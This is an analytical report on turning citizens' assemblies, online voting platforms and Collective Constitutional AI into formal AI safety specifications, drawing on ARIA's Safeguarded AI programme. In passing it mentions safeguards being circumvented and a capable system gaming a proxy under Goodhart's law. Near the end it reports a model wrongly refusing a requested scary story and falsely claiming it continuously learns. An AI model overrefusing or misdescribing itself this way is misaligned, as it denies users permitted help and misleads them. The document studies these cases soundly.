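# Turning deliberative and participatory processes into formal AI safety specifications

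## What a formal safety specification needs from human judgement

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that carry a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot show a powerful system to be safe, because testers may miss the failure that matters. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants ask for more than a clean test record, and Dalrymple and colleagues want standards at least as strict for AI systems that could do comparable damage.

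A guarantee of this kind means that the system keeps to a formal specification, which is a statement in mathematics or logic of which effects are acceptable, exact enough for a computer to check. Someone has to decide what goes into it. Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as encoding "societal risk criteria" that collective deliberation should ideally determine. Most of their paper is about the engineering, though, and how the public would do this is still an open problem. People deliberate in ordinary language, with words such as "harm" and "rarely" that mean different things to different speakers, and someone has to make those words exact before a computer can check anything against them.

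### World model, specification, verifier

The proposal has three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a probability distribution over what may happen next. It can also return a set of distributions when the modeller doesn't know, for example, how people will behave.

The second part is the formal specification. The third is the verifier, a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The strongest verifiers produce a proof that a small, simple program can recheck. When a proof isn't feasible, a verifier may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that improves with more computing time.

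In Dalrymple and colleagues' notation, a policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the AI system picks its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. The specification $\psi$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ and world model $m$ a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy leads to harm in that model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies "in some permissible set". Human judgement is therefore needed to choose both $\psi$, which fixes what the number measures, and the permissible set, which fixes how large the number may be. Dalrymple and colleagues leave both choices open, and mathematics alone cannot settle them.

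### What a proof leaves open

A proof about an AI system can be flawless and the system still dangerous, for two separate reasons.

One problem is that the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps warrants a confidence of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ that the real system will behave as proved. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and each step takes an hour, this lower bound falls to about 42% after a year (8,760 steps). Better modelling, and monitors that check for signs of error while the system runs, can at least reduce this problem.

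The other reason is that the specification may be wrong, which better modelling does not fix. The verifier takes the specification as given, so a proof can succeed even if the specification forbids the wrong thing or leaves out something that people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and even with all those facts, people disagree about whether some edge cases count as harm. An engineer can substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, but a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

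A rule can be left in plain language for an AI model to interpret, but nobody can say in advance how a black-box model will interpret it. Dalrymple and colleagues put this option at level 2 on a scale of specifications that runs from 0 (none at all) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts). The scale ranks approaches by how much safety each would bring if it worked. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula whose individual concepts come from trained neural networks, which moves the vagueness into the networks and makes it harder to see.

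Progress in automated proof makes this more pressing. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's statement of aims from May 2026, points out that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people then need to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues see an advantage in this because regulators and outsiders can read and challenge a written specification, which they can hardly do with a training procedure. They also reply to critics, fairly, that the difficulty is not unique to their approach, since most other approaches to AI safety need a formal account of what the system should aim for, but this doesn't make the difficulty any smaller.

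### Harm definition and risk tolerance

Two of the missing inputs, a harm definition and a risk tolerance, can come only from people. A harm definition specifies which events or states count as harm. A risk tolerance sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm over a stated period and population. Engineers can measure how often an event happens, but deciding whether it is bad, and how much of it is too much, takes human judgement.

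In its usual form, a checkable requirement combines the two:

$$P(\text{harm occurs within time } T) \le p$$

The harm definition supplies the event inside the brackets, and the risk tolerance supplies $T$, $p$ and the population they apply to. If $p$ is set to zero, no controller could meet the specification in any world model where storms bring down power lines at random. Open-ended demands do not fit the form either. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to do more, and "as much public benefit as possible" can never be completely satisfied.

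### An invented example: the electricity grid

The following case is invented. An AI system controls a regional electricity grid. The people of the region have discussed what they expect of it, and they agree on one sentence: no household that depends on electrical medical equipment should go without power for long. As public input goes, this is unusually good. It is specific, it names the people at risk, and hardly anyone would object to it. A verifier can do nothing with it yet, because it still needs answers to these questions:

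- Which households? The grid operator may keep a register of customers with medical equipment, which is exact but misses everyone who never signed up. "Anyone who needs a ventilator" includes them, but no database holds that list.
- What counts as being without power? The voltage may fall to zero, or only too low for the equipment. A home with a charged battery may or may not count.
- How long is "for long"? Suppose the answer is four hours without a break. A controller could then restore supply for one minute in every four hours and break no rule, which is Goodhart's law at work. A total of four hours in any 24 would close that gap.
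- How often? Perhaps one long outage is already a harm, or perhaps harm begins with the second in a month.
- Over what period does the limit apply? A probability per year and a probability over the lifetime of the system are very different promises.
- Which outages are the system's doing? A storm fells a line, and the system then chooses which district to disconnect so that the rest of the grid survives.

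Judging whether the system is responsible for a harm requires a baseline. Ammann suggests that a specification might set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. But a power grid needs constant balancing of supply and demand, so doing nothing would be catastrophic, and almost any controller would look good by comparison. The human control room that the system replaced might be a fairer baseline. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and the public's sentence doesn't specify which one they had in mind.

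With every blank filled, the requirement might read as follows (these numbers are also invented): for each household on the medical register, the probability that within a calendar year its supply fails for more than four hours in any 24, where the former control room would have kept it on, is at most 1 in 10,000. If the register holds 4,000 households and outages strike them independently, this still permits a one-in-three chance each year that at least one of them suffers such an outage. (Real outages are not independent, since one fault can cut power to a whole street.) A participant who said "almost never" could have meant this limit, or could have meant that the chance of any such outage across the region should be at most 1 in 10,000, which on the same assumptions is more than three thousand times stricter.

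The answers also affect the world model, which must be detailed enough to express the specification. A grid model that stops at the substation contains no households, so nobody can use it to state or prove the requirement.

### Three ways of asking

A citizens' assembly is a group that organisers select by lottery to resemble the public. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, usually in prose. In the grid case, it would be well suited to debating whether households off the register deserve the same protection, because that question requires weighing reasons and hearing from the people affected.

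An input platform is an online tool that collects statements, votes or rankings from many people. It can reach far more people than a meeting can, and it shows where they disagree. But each person spends only a few minutes on it, so it works best with short statements that need little background.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists and combining them. It suits questions with a true answer that nobody has measured well, such as how long home ventilators of various ages run on battery. Grid engineers and doctors have no special standing on how many failed ventilators are too many. The two kinds of question are easy to confuse when a single number, like the four hours above, depends on both.

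### How this became a funded research problem

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, ran a £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, then directed by Dalrymple, to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that use a world model and a specification to keep other AI systems within safe limits. In its call for proposals of 15 October 2024, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It asked which tools would best let representative groups deliberate and decide on safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and which voting or bargaining rules could handle disagreements that discussion cannot resolve. It also asked how to elicit societal risk curves, the graphs that nuclear and aviation safety specialists use to relate the frequency of accidents to the number of deaths. The call also covered the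 governance of AI research organisations and the fair distribution of economic gains.

ARIA wanted results that would shape the design of real systems, and it named four kinds of output:

- mathematical theories, for instance as problems on which to train the programme's proof-finding AI;
- algorithms that software for world models and specifications could call on;
- decision-making processes that an organisation could write into its bylaws;
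- philosophical or strategic insights that change how people decide about such systems.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for this strand lists six funded teams. Judging by their titles, two of the projects directly address the content of specifications. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick leads *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*, which applies social choice theory to conflicting views on risk. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads *Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure*, which seeks to draw specifications from deliberative processes. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute received funding to build a research field around better formal models of society. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law, and Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations works on governance models for AI research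 organisations. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, study how to verify safety without exposing private information.

In the November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning area because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA put that area's £18 million into a broader toolkit for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned round of projects on cyber-physical systems (software that runs physical equipment such as power grids) and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had come to look less likely.

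The work on public input is formally unchanged. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the main programme page, says that contracts, funding and objectives will stay the same in the tooling area, which includes this work. Ammann's statement of aims still puts eliciting and aggregating preferences first among the social questions. But the work has lost some of its intended users. The machine-learning area was going to train its systems on the mathematical theories, and the organisation at its centre was going to be the first to adopt the decision-making processes. The cyber-physical round might have tested a sentence like the one about medical equipment on a real grid. Cybersecurity gives the public less to deliberate about, since engineers mostly agree on what a break-in is. Ammann still lists grid balancing among the applications the tools could serve, though.

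ARIA's *Funded projects* page still has a separate heading for sociotechnical integration, the programme's name for this strand. Under the 2024 call's timetable, the longest of the six grants would have ended around September 2026. ARIA had also planned a second phase, with £1 million to evaluate such systems' effects on society and a call expected around late 2026. The current funding page, titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists no such call. The only open call is for cybersecurity, where ARIA has already committed £22 million to eight projects, more than six times what it offered for all the sociotechnical work in 2024.

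## What citizens' assemblies can decide and how precise their answers are

The usefulness of an assembly's answer depends heavily on the question, and some questions should not go to an assembly. If organisers ask how the grid should behave, they will get a sentence like the one in the invented example. A drafter (the person, organisation or AI model that turns public input into a specification) may be able to use the answer if organisers instead ask how many hours without power are too many for someone on a home ventilator.

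### Which questions suit an assembly

A citizens' assembly is slow, and most of its members are not specialists. Its authority comes from their resemblance to the public and from their having heard the arguments. An assembly is therefore suited to questions about what a society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists have no special standing on these questions, and the answers won't go out of date between the assembly's meetings.

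Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical faults. If the grid controller starts disconnecting the wrong substations, somebody has to read the logs within hours. If the fault is a security hole, sharing its details with dozens of people could create a new danger.

It is harder to say who should decide in an emergency, because the response needs both speed and public authority. One solution is for an assembly to decide in advance, for example in spring, which districts the operator may disconnect first and for how long. The operator would then act within those limits during a winter storm. Afterwards an assembly could review whether the operator had respected them, though it would depend on engineers to explain what happened.

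A formal specification is itself a limit set in advance, which is the main reason to look to assemblies for its content. The limit needn't be permanent. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) suggests that a democratic process's remit could make its rules binding for only two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark.

### How much evidence is enough

This division of labour seems to assume that specialists can establish the facts without making value judgements and then hand them over. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) presents an objection well known in philosophy of science, the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would want far more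 evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to steps that come before any conclusion. Several pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer makes stricter regulation more likely than one who doesn't.

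The same thing could easily happen with the grid. Suppose tests show that old ventilator batteries last a median of six hours, but one in twenty fails within two. An engineer who tells the assembly "about six hours" has decided, probably without noticing, that the people whose batteries fail early don't affect the limit.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The engineer would then report the whole spread of battery lives. This helps, but Rudner had already pointed out that stating a probability means accepting a claim about that probability, and scientists have to classify Douglas's slides before they can calculate a probability from them.

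I think the better reply is to concede that specialists' work involves values and ask who should choose them. An assembly can decide in advance which way to err. For example, it could instruct engineers to count every doubtful battery as a failure, or say how confident they must be before they treat a substation as reliable. The engineers then apply the instruction and publish the borderline cases. They will still make many small judgements that no assembly sees, so the division between citizens and specialists is a matter of degree, and an assembly's answer depends partly on who briefs it.

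### From the lottery to the final wording

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) documents one assembly from the first letter to the last vote. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Demoscan, a Swiss association for democratic innovation, designed the procedure.

Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses in the French-speaking region. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers in a lottery weighted to make the group more closely match the population in age, sex, education and political position.

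Weighting can only work on those who volunteer. People who placed themselves at the right-hand end of the political scale (8 to 10 out of 10) made up 11.2% of the respondents, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the final group. A random group can also easily miss small minorities. If one person in a thousand depends on a ventilator, a random group of 40 has about a 4% chance of including one, so an assembly about the power grid would have to invite ventilator users as witnesses.

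The four days ran as follows:

- **Day 1:** Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center introduced the technology, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation and digital sovereignty.
- **Day 2:** After further expert hearings, small groups wrote down the issues they thought most important. A preference vote followed, and the day ended with eight clusters of issues.
- **Day 3:** The members reduced these to five, and a working group for each wrote one or two objectives.
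- **Day 4:** The groups drafted proposals. The full assembly debated them, settled some choices by vote and watched as the text changed on a large screen.

The members settled the wording on the last day, in the same session as the final votes. They seem to have been happy with it. In an exit survey of 39 members, satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4 out of 11. They also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8, although the organising centre had supplied the main expert. But they approved only the French text, and the published English version is a translation they never voted on. A formal specification written from it would also lack the assembly's approval, and it would be much further from what the members said.

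### A Belgian panel and an American poll

Belgium ran a similar process at national level during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organised the panel and chose AI as its theme. According to Agence Europe (2024), the ministry sent 16,000 invitations to find 60 members. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and approved nine key messages, which the Belgian presidency published that year as *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*.

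The panel's text contains numbers, but they are forecasts. It cites the International Monetary Fund for an expected loss of 7% of jobs, then recommends that AI "must help people without replacing them". The panel doesn't say how many lost jobs would be too many. The members also suggest a minimum age for "certain AI applications", without giving the age or naming the applications. A lawyer or an engineer could supply both, but they would be making a decision that the panel left open.

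A Deliberative Poll is another way to get precise answers. Participants don't draft anything. They answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with access to experts, and answer the questionnaire again. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used this method with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Stanford compared them with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, which helps separate the effect of deliberation from that of events in the news.

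The questions concerned proposals in Colorado's AI Act, a law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare, so legislators and the questionnaire's writers had fixed the wording before anyone met. A poll like this can test as exact a limit as its organisers want, such as four hours in any 24, and measure the percentage who support it. With 52 people, that percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. But participants who think the proposal regulates the wrong event can only vote against it.

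The law did not last. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. A working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders set up by the governor then produced the framework for a weaker law, which passed in less than two weeks. Exact answers tend to go out of date sooner, because opinions on the exact terms of a clause lose much of their use when the clause disappears, while a judgement about who should answer for a wrong decision can carry over to the next bill.

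### Marking the Swiss proposals

How far are an assembly's own words from something a verifier could use? The Swiss proposals make a reasonable test, because EPFL published their complete final wording. The table below marks each one for four things:

- **Event:** something that may happen and that the members want to prevent, limit or respond to.
- **Boundary:** where the event starts to count, or how much of it is acceptable.
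- **Probability:** how likely or how frequent the event may be.
- **Responsible party:** who must act or pay. The original headings, "for society" and "for policymakers", are too broad to count.

Each entry gives the content that justifies the mark. "Partly" means the wording only suggests such content, and a dash means there is none. The report's summary gives a total of 20 proposals, but the English text contains 19.

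| Proposal, shortened | Event | Boundary | Probability | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Politicians, experts and citizens jointly guide and assess AI strategies | – | – | – | partly: three groups, none in charge |
| 2. Strengthen AI research | – | – | – | – |
| 3. Create a federal AI office whose strategy respects human rights and Swiss values | – | – | – | the new office |
| 4. Secure lasting funds for AI research and development | – | – | – | – |
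| 5. Support associations, media and schools in informing people and addressing dependency | partly: dependency | – | – | partly: associations, media, schools |
| 6. Hold local events that put human contact first | – | – | – | – |
| 7. Create pools of experts for training and risk prevention | – | – | – | partly: the pools of experts |
| 8. Increase funding for social, cultural, sporting and artistic activities | – | – | – | – |
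| 9. Adopt protective measures and adapt training as work changes | – | – | – | – |
| 10. Spend a share of umbrella organisations' and unions' funds on retraining | job losses due to AI | – | – | umbrella organisations and unions |
| 11. Tax providers that cause lasting job losses through AI | job losses due to AI | partly: "lasting" | – | providers |
| 12. Rethink career transitions, for example through unemployment insurance | – | – | – | – |
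| 13. Create a tamper-proof label for human creation | partly: false claims of human origin | – | – | – |
| 14. Let authors refuse the use and modification of their work by AI | use or modification after a refusal | the author's refusal | – | – |
| 15. Give the label federal recognition and support | – | – | – | the federal government |
| 16. Strengthen copyright in national and international law | – | – | – | – |
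| 17. Teach data protection and scam prevention from childhood | partly: scams | – | – | – |
| 18. Pass legislation and set up an independent body to audit good practice | – | – | – | the audit body |
| 19. Create a federal task force against cybercrime that AI intensifies | cybercrime | – | – | the task force |

Four of the 19 proposals name an event outright, one gives a boundary, six name a responsible party, and none gives a probability. Some of these marks are debatable, but even if every "partly" became a full mark, only two proposals would give a boundary. Proposal 14 could count as a ban, with a permitted probability of zero. It is the closest to a checkable rule, though it leaves open whether training a model on a book counts as "use" and who has to keep track of the refusals. Proposal 11 looks exact but would be hard to apply. "Because of AI" requires a baseline, just as the grid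 did, and "provider" could mean the company that built the system or the employer that bought it.

The organisers asked these 40 people for concrete proposals to society and politicians, not for a threshold. By that standard "create a federal office" is concrete, although it leaves the office to set the boundaries. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, started from a numerical target, a cut in emissions of at least 40% by 2030 compared with 1990. Its proposals included lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. The president rejected this, but compliance would have been easy to measure. Assemblies can produce numbers when the task calls for them, at least for familiar quantities such as a speed limit, which is much easier to discuss than a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year.

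### Why agreement so often comes in open wording

Groups also drift towards loose language, even when they try to be exact, because people who disagree deeply can still reach an agreement if they leave part of it unsettled. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how they often settle on an abstract principle and leave its application open, as the writers of constitutions do with "equality" or "freedom of speech". "Swiss values" in proposal 3 works in the same way. Everyone can vote for the phrase, though each may expect something different from the new office.

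Sunstein was more interested in agreements that settle a particular case and leave the theory open. People can agree to protect an endangered species even if some care about nature for its own sake, others about ecological stability, and others about medicines the species might yield.

Assembly members can help shape a specification without agreeing on their reasons, because a verifier doesn't use them. Organisers could present cases, such as a ventilator user with a charged battery who loses power for five hours, and ask whether each outcome is acceptable. A drafter would then look for a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes that fits the members' verdicts. The risk is that no single boundary fits them all, though the disagreement would then be visible.

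*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes an online dialogue process with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. It warns that people on different sides typically agree more easily on abstract statements than on specific ones, so a method that selects for agreement may favour bland wording. The results partly fit this pattern. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity had the support of at least 93% on each side, while a demand to end occupation and settlement expansion had 84%. But the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, though very concrete, had 92% support and ranked first among the demands to world leaders. The participants were volunteers already committed to peacebuilding, so these figures probably overstate how much the two publics would agree.

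Discussion also made one rule more precise. Israeli Jewish participants had named "the justification for the attack on October 7th" as a red line, something the other side must not say. When they reviewed it, some worried that it would also forbid any talk of why the attack happened. They then distinguished justifying the attack, which meant claiming it was morally right, from explaining its causes, and kept the ban only on justifying it. A simple vote might well have missed this distinction, which came from an objection to the wording.

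### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI system that writes statements for a group to agree on. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked in the experiment DeepMind published in 2024. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts candidate group statements, and a second predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading candidates. The participants rank these themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and then rank revised statements. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

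People acting as mediators wrote competing statements, but participants preferred the machine's. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56%. Tessler and colleagues also report that the groups ended up less divided and that the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. The experiment used convenience samples from a crowd-sourcing platform and then repeated the main findings in a representative sample, so *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) is wrong to describe all 5,734 participants as a representative sample of UK residents.

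The system's design gives some reason to think that choosing wording for broad endorsement makes it less precise. DeepMind's researchers removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. Nothing in that election rewards exact wording. Suppose five people's limits for a power cut are one, two, four, eight and twelve hours. "Nobody should be without power for long" suits all five, since each can read it in their own way. "No more than four hours" fully suits only one. In a vote between the two sentences, the vague one would probably win by four to one.

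The evidence is mixed. Participants rated the machine's statements higher than the human ones for clarity and informativeness. Clarity ratings are a weak guide to precision, though, because most readers would also call "not for long" clear. Tessler and colleagues say that the statements from small groups had real content, but warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then merging the results in two further rounds, which would let participants inspect the statements at every level. That might help people trust the result, but each round selects for agreement again, so a number included after the first round could easily be dropped by the third.

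Other researchers have criticised the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the Schulze method can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, so the method did not guarantee the generous treatment of minorities seen in the experiment. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for such tools but accepts that their components, though successful in carefully designed settings, have not yet worked reliably across deployments.

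For specifications, a small change to the task may be more useful than a better consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that a different prompt could make the machine bring out areas of disagreement. A drafter would learn more from "three of you mean four hours and two mean eight" than from a sentence all five support. Organisers could also require every candidate statement to contain a number, to keep vague ones off the ballot.

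### The project on deliberative safety specifications

Ovadya's project at the AI & Democracy Foundation addresses this problem most directly. The foundation's *Adoption* page describes it in one sentence, saying that under ARIA's programme the foundation designs deliberative processes "for defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI systems" and coordinates their implementation. As of early December 2026, no report, protocol or specification from the project appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its participants chose thresholds, judged cases or wrote prose for somebody else to formalise.

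The foundation's related work includes a guide to commissioning a deliberative process. *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026) collects examples of deliberative processes that countries have written into law, with the clauses that make them binding. The collection is useful to anyone who wants a government to act on an assembly's answer, but it doesn't make the answer more precise.

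Results may still be published, because ARIA's 2024 call required the funded work to be open-access. ARIA now says that success would mean specifications that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Assemblies and the Habermas Machine already measure endorsement fairly well. A harder test would be to show participants the exact version, including the figures of four hours and 1 in 10,000, and see whether they still endorse it.

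## Turning online votes and rankings into written rules

Forty people can debate a proposal for four days, but they are a small sample of a country, let alone of a chatbot's users. Two AI companies have each collected input online from about 1,000 people and turned it into rules for their models. Both companies produced plain-language rules for an AI model to interpret, which is level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. These are not formal specifications, so a verifier would have nothing exact to check. But the organisers published many of the steps between the public's input and the final wording, so readers can see who drafted what and where the meaning changed.

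### Collecting statements for a public constitution

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model then compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices become training data. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, tried this with principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

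A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. People could take part only if they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. The organisers added this filter because pilots without it attracted spam. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest than reading about AI and discussing it, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the public they represented.

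Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project did the first drafting and ran this stage, with input from Liane Lovitt at Anthropic. Participants in pilots without examples had often been confused about what to propose, so the team wrote 21 "seed" statements to open the vote, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution.

Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. The final text gives some reason to doubt this, since nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in it, some almost word for word. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's list. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* gives examples of public principles that resemble the company's own. One of them, on "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair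 treatment, and protection against discrimination", was a seed that the organisers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution. The participants did vote for it, so it belongs in the result, but it is poor evidence that the public and the company reached the same idea independently.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the organisers kept 275 after moderation. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, but reworded statements to save them where they could. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but whether an AI agent with access to email should report illegal activity is a policy question that a moderator should not decide.

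### How Polis finds consensus

The vote took place on Polis, an open-source input platform. Participants see one short statement at a time and click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on, though in this version only after casting 30 votes. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, so on average each voted on about one in seven of the 275 statements.

Polis looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It compares everyone's votes, places people with similar voting records close together on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement $s$ then gets a score for group-aware consensus:

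$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Polis estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree with the statement, then multiplies these probabilities to get a score. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree. About 72% of all participants are then in favour, enough to win almost any ordinary vote, but the score is only $0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.285$. With 72% support in both groups, it would be 0.52. The multiplication therefore protects the smaller group from having the larger one's views imposed on it.

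A participant who passes on a statement lowers its score as much as one who disagrees, so a statement can score poorly because people are unsure about it. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds, so the same votes can produce different scores. A statement with 90% support in each of two groups scores 0.81, but if the software splits the same participants into four groups, each with 90% support, the statement scores 0.66.

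Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the public largely agrees on how chatbots should behave. But part of the agreement must come from the kind of statement people submitted, since hardly anyone will vote against "The AI should tell the truth".

### From 275 statements to 75 principles

Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic turned the votes into a constitution. To set a cut-off, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took public statements from the top of the consensus ranking until those also contained 95 ideas. The resulting threshold was a consensus score of 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss it.

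The team chose this cut-off because they had not changed the training procedure and thought it more likely to work with a constitution of familiar length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "true" reference point for the threshold. The length of a company document therefore determined how much agreement was enough, and because the threshold was close to the median, a slightly longer document would have allowed quite a few more statements.

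Three people then independently combined similar statements and settled their differences by discussion, so that an idea would not count more just because many participants had submitted it. This removed a lot of repetition, but a little meaning was lost too. One participant had asked for balanced information on both sides "of the political spectrum", and another for all sides of "a question or political disagreement". In the merged statement, these became "all sides of a situation", which drops the reference to politics.

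Finally, the team reworded each statement to fit the template "Choose the response that…", because the training method compares responses. The table follows one statement through the process. Huang and colleagues give its first two versions, and the last row is the only principle about sexual harassment in the final constitution.

| Step | Drafter | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | a participant | "Never sexually harass" |
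| Moderation | the organisers | "The AI should never sexually harass users." |
| Vote | participants, who could not edit it | the same |
| Rewriting | the four researchers | the template, then "is least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |

Together, these seemingly harmless rewordings changed the rule, and nobody outside the team voted on the result. The participant had set an absolute ban, but the principle compares two responses, so if both harass the user, the milder one is preferred. The participant also named no victim. The moderators added "users", which leaves out a harassing message that the model helps a user send to a colleague. The test also became whether users would view a response as harassment. The phrase "least likely to be viewed as" appears in several of Anthropic's own principles, so the drafters may have just reused familiar wording.

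The last of the three wordings is the furthest from anything a verifier could use because it is a comparison and sets no limit, whereas "never" at least sets a clear risk tolerance of zero.

### What the trained model did

The public constitution has 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, with about half of their concepts in common. The public one puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Thomas Liao, then at Anthropic, trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

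The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters also chatted with both models and picked the responses they preferred. Their choices showed no significant difference in helpfulness, but the models were 22 points apart on a second score, which corresponds to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better.

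The team acknowledges that none of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Some responses suggest that it followed a few principles too well. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, which the team links to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". The participant behind that principle may well have meant that the AI itself shouldn't frighten people. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and described how it continuously improved. The team traces this to a principle that favours responses which indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". The same constitution calls for truthfulness in several places, but it has no rule for which principle takes priority.

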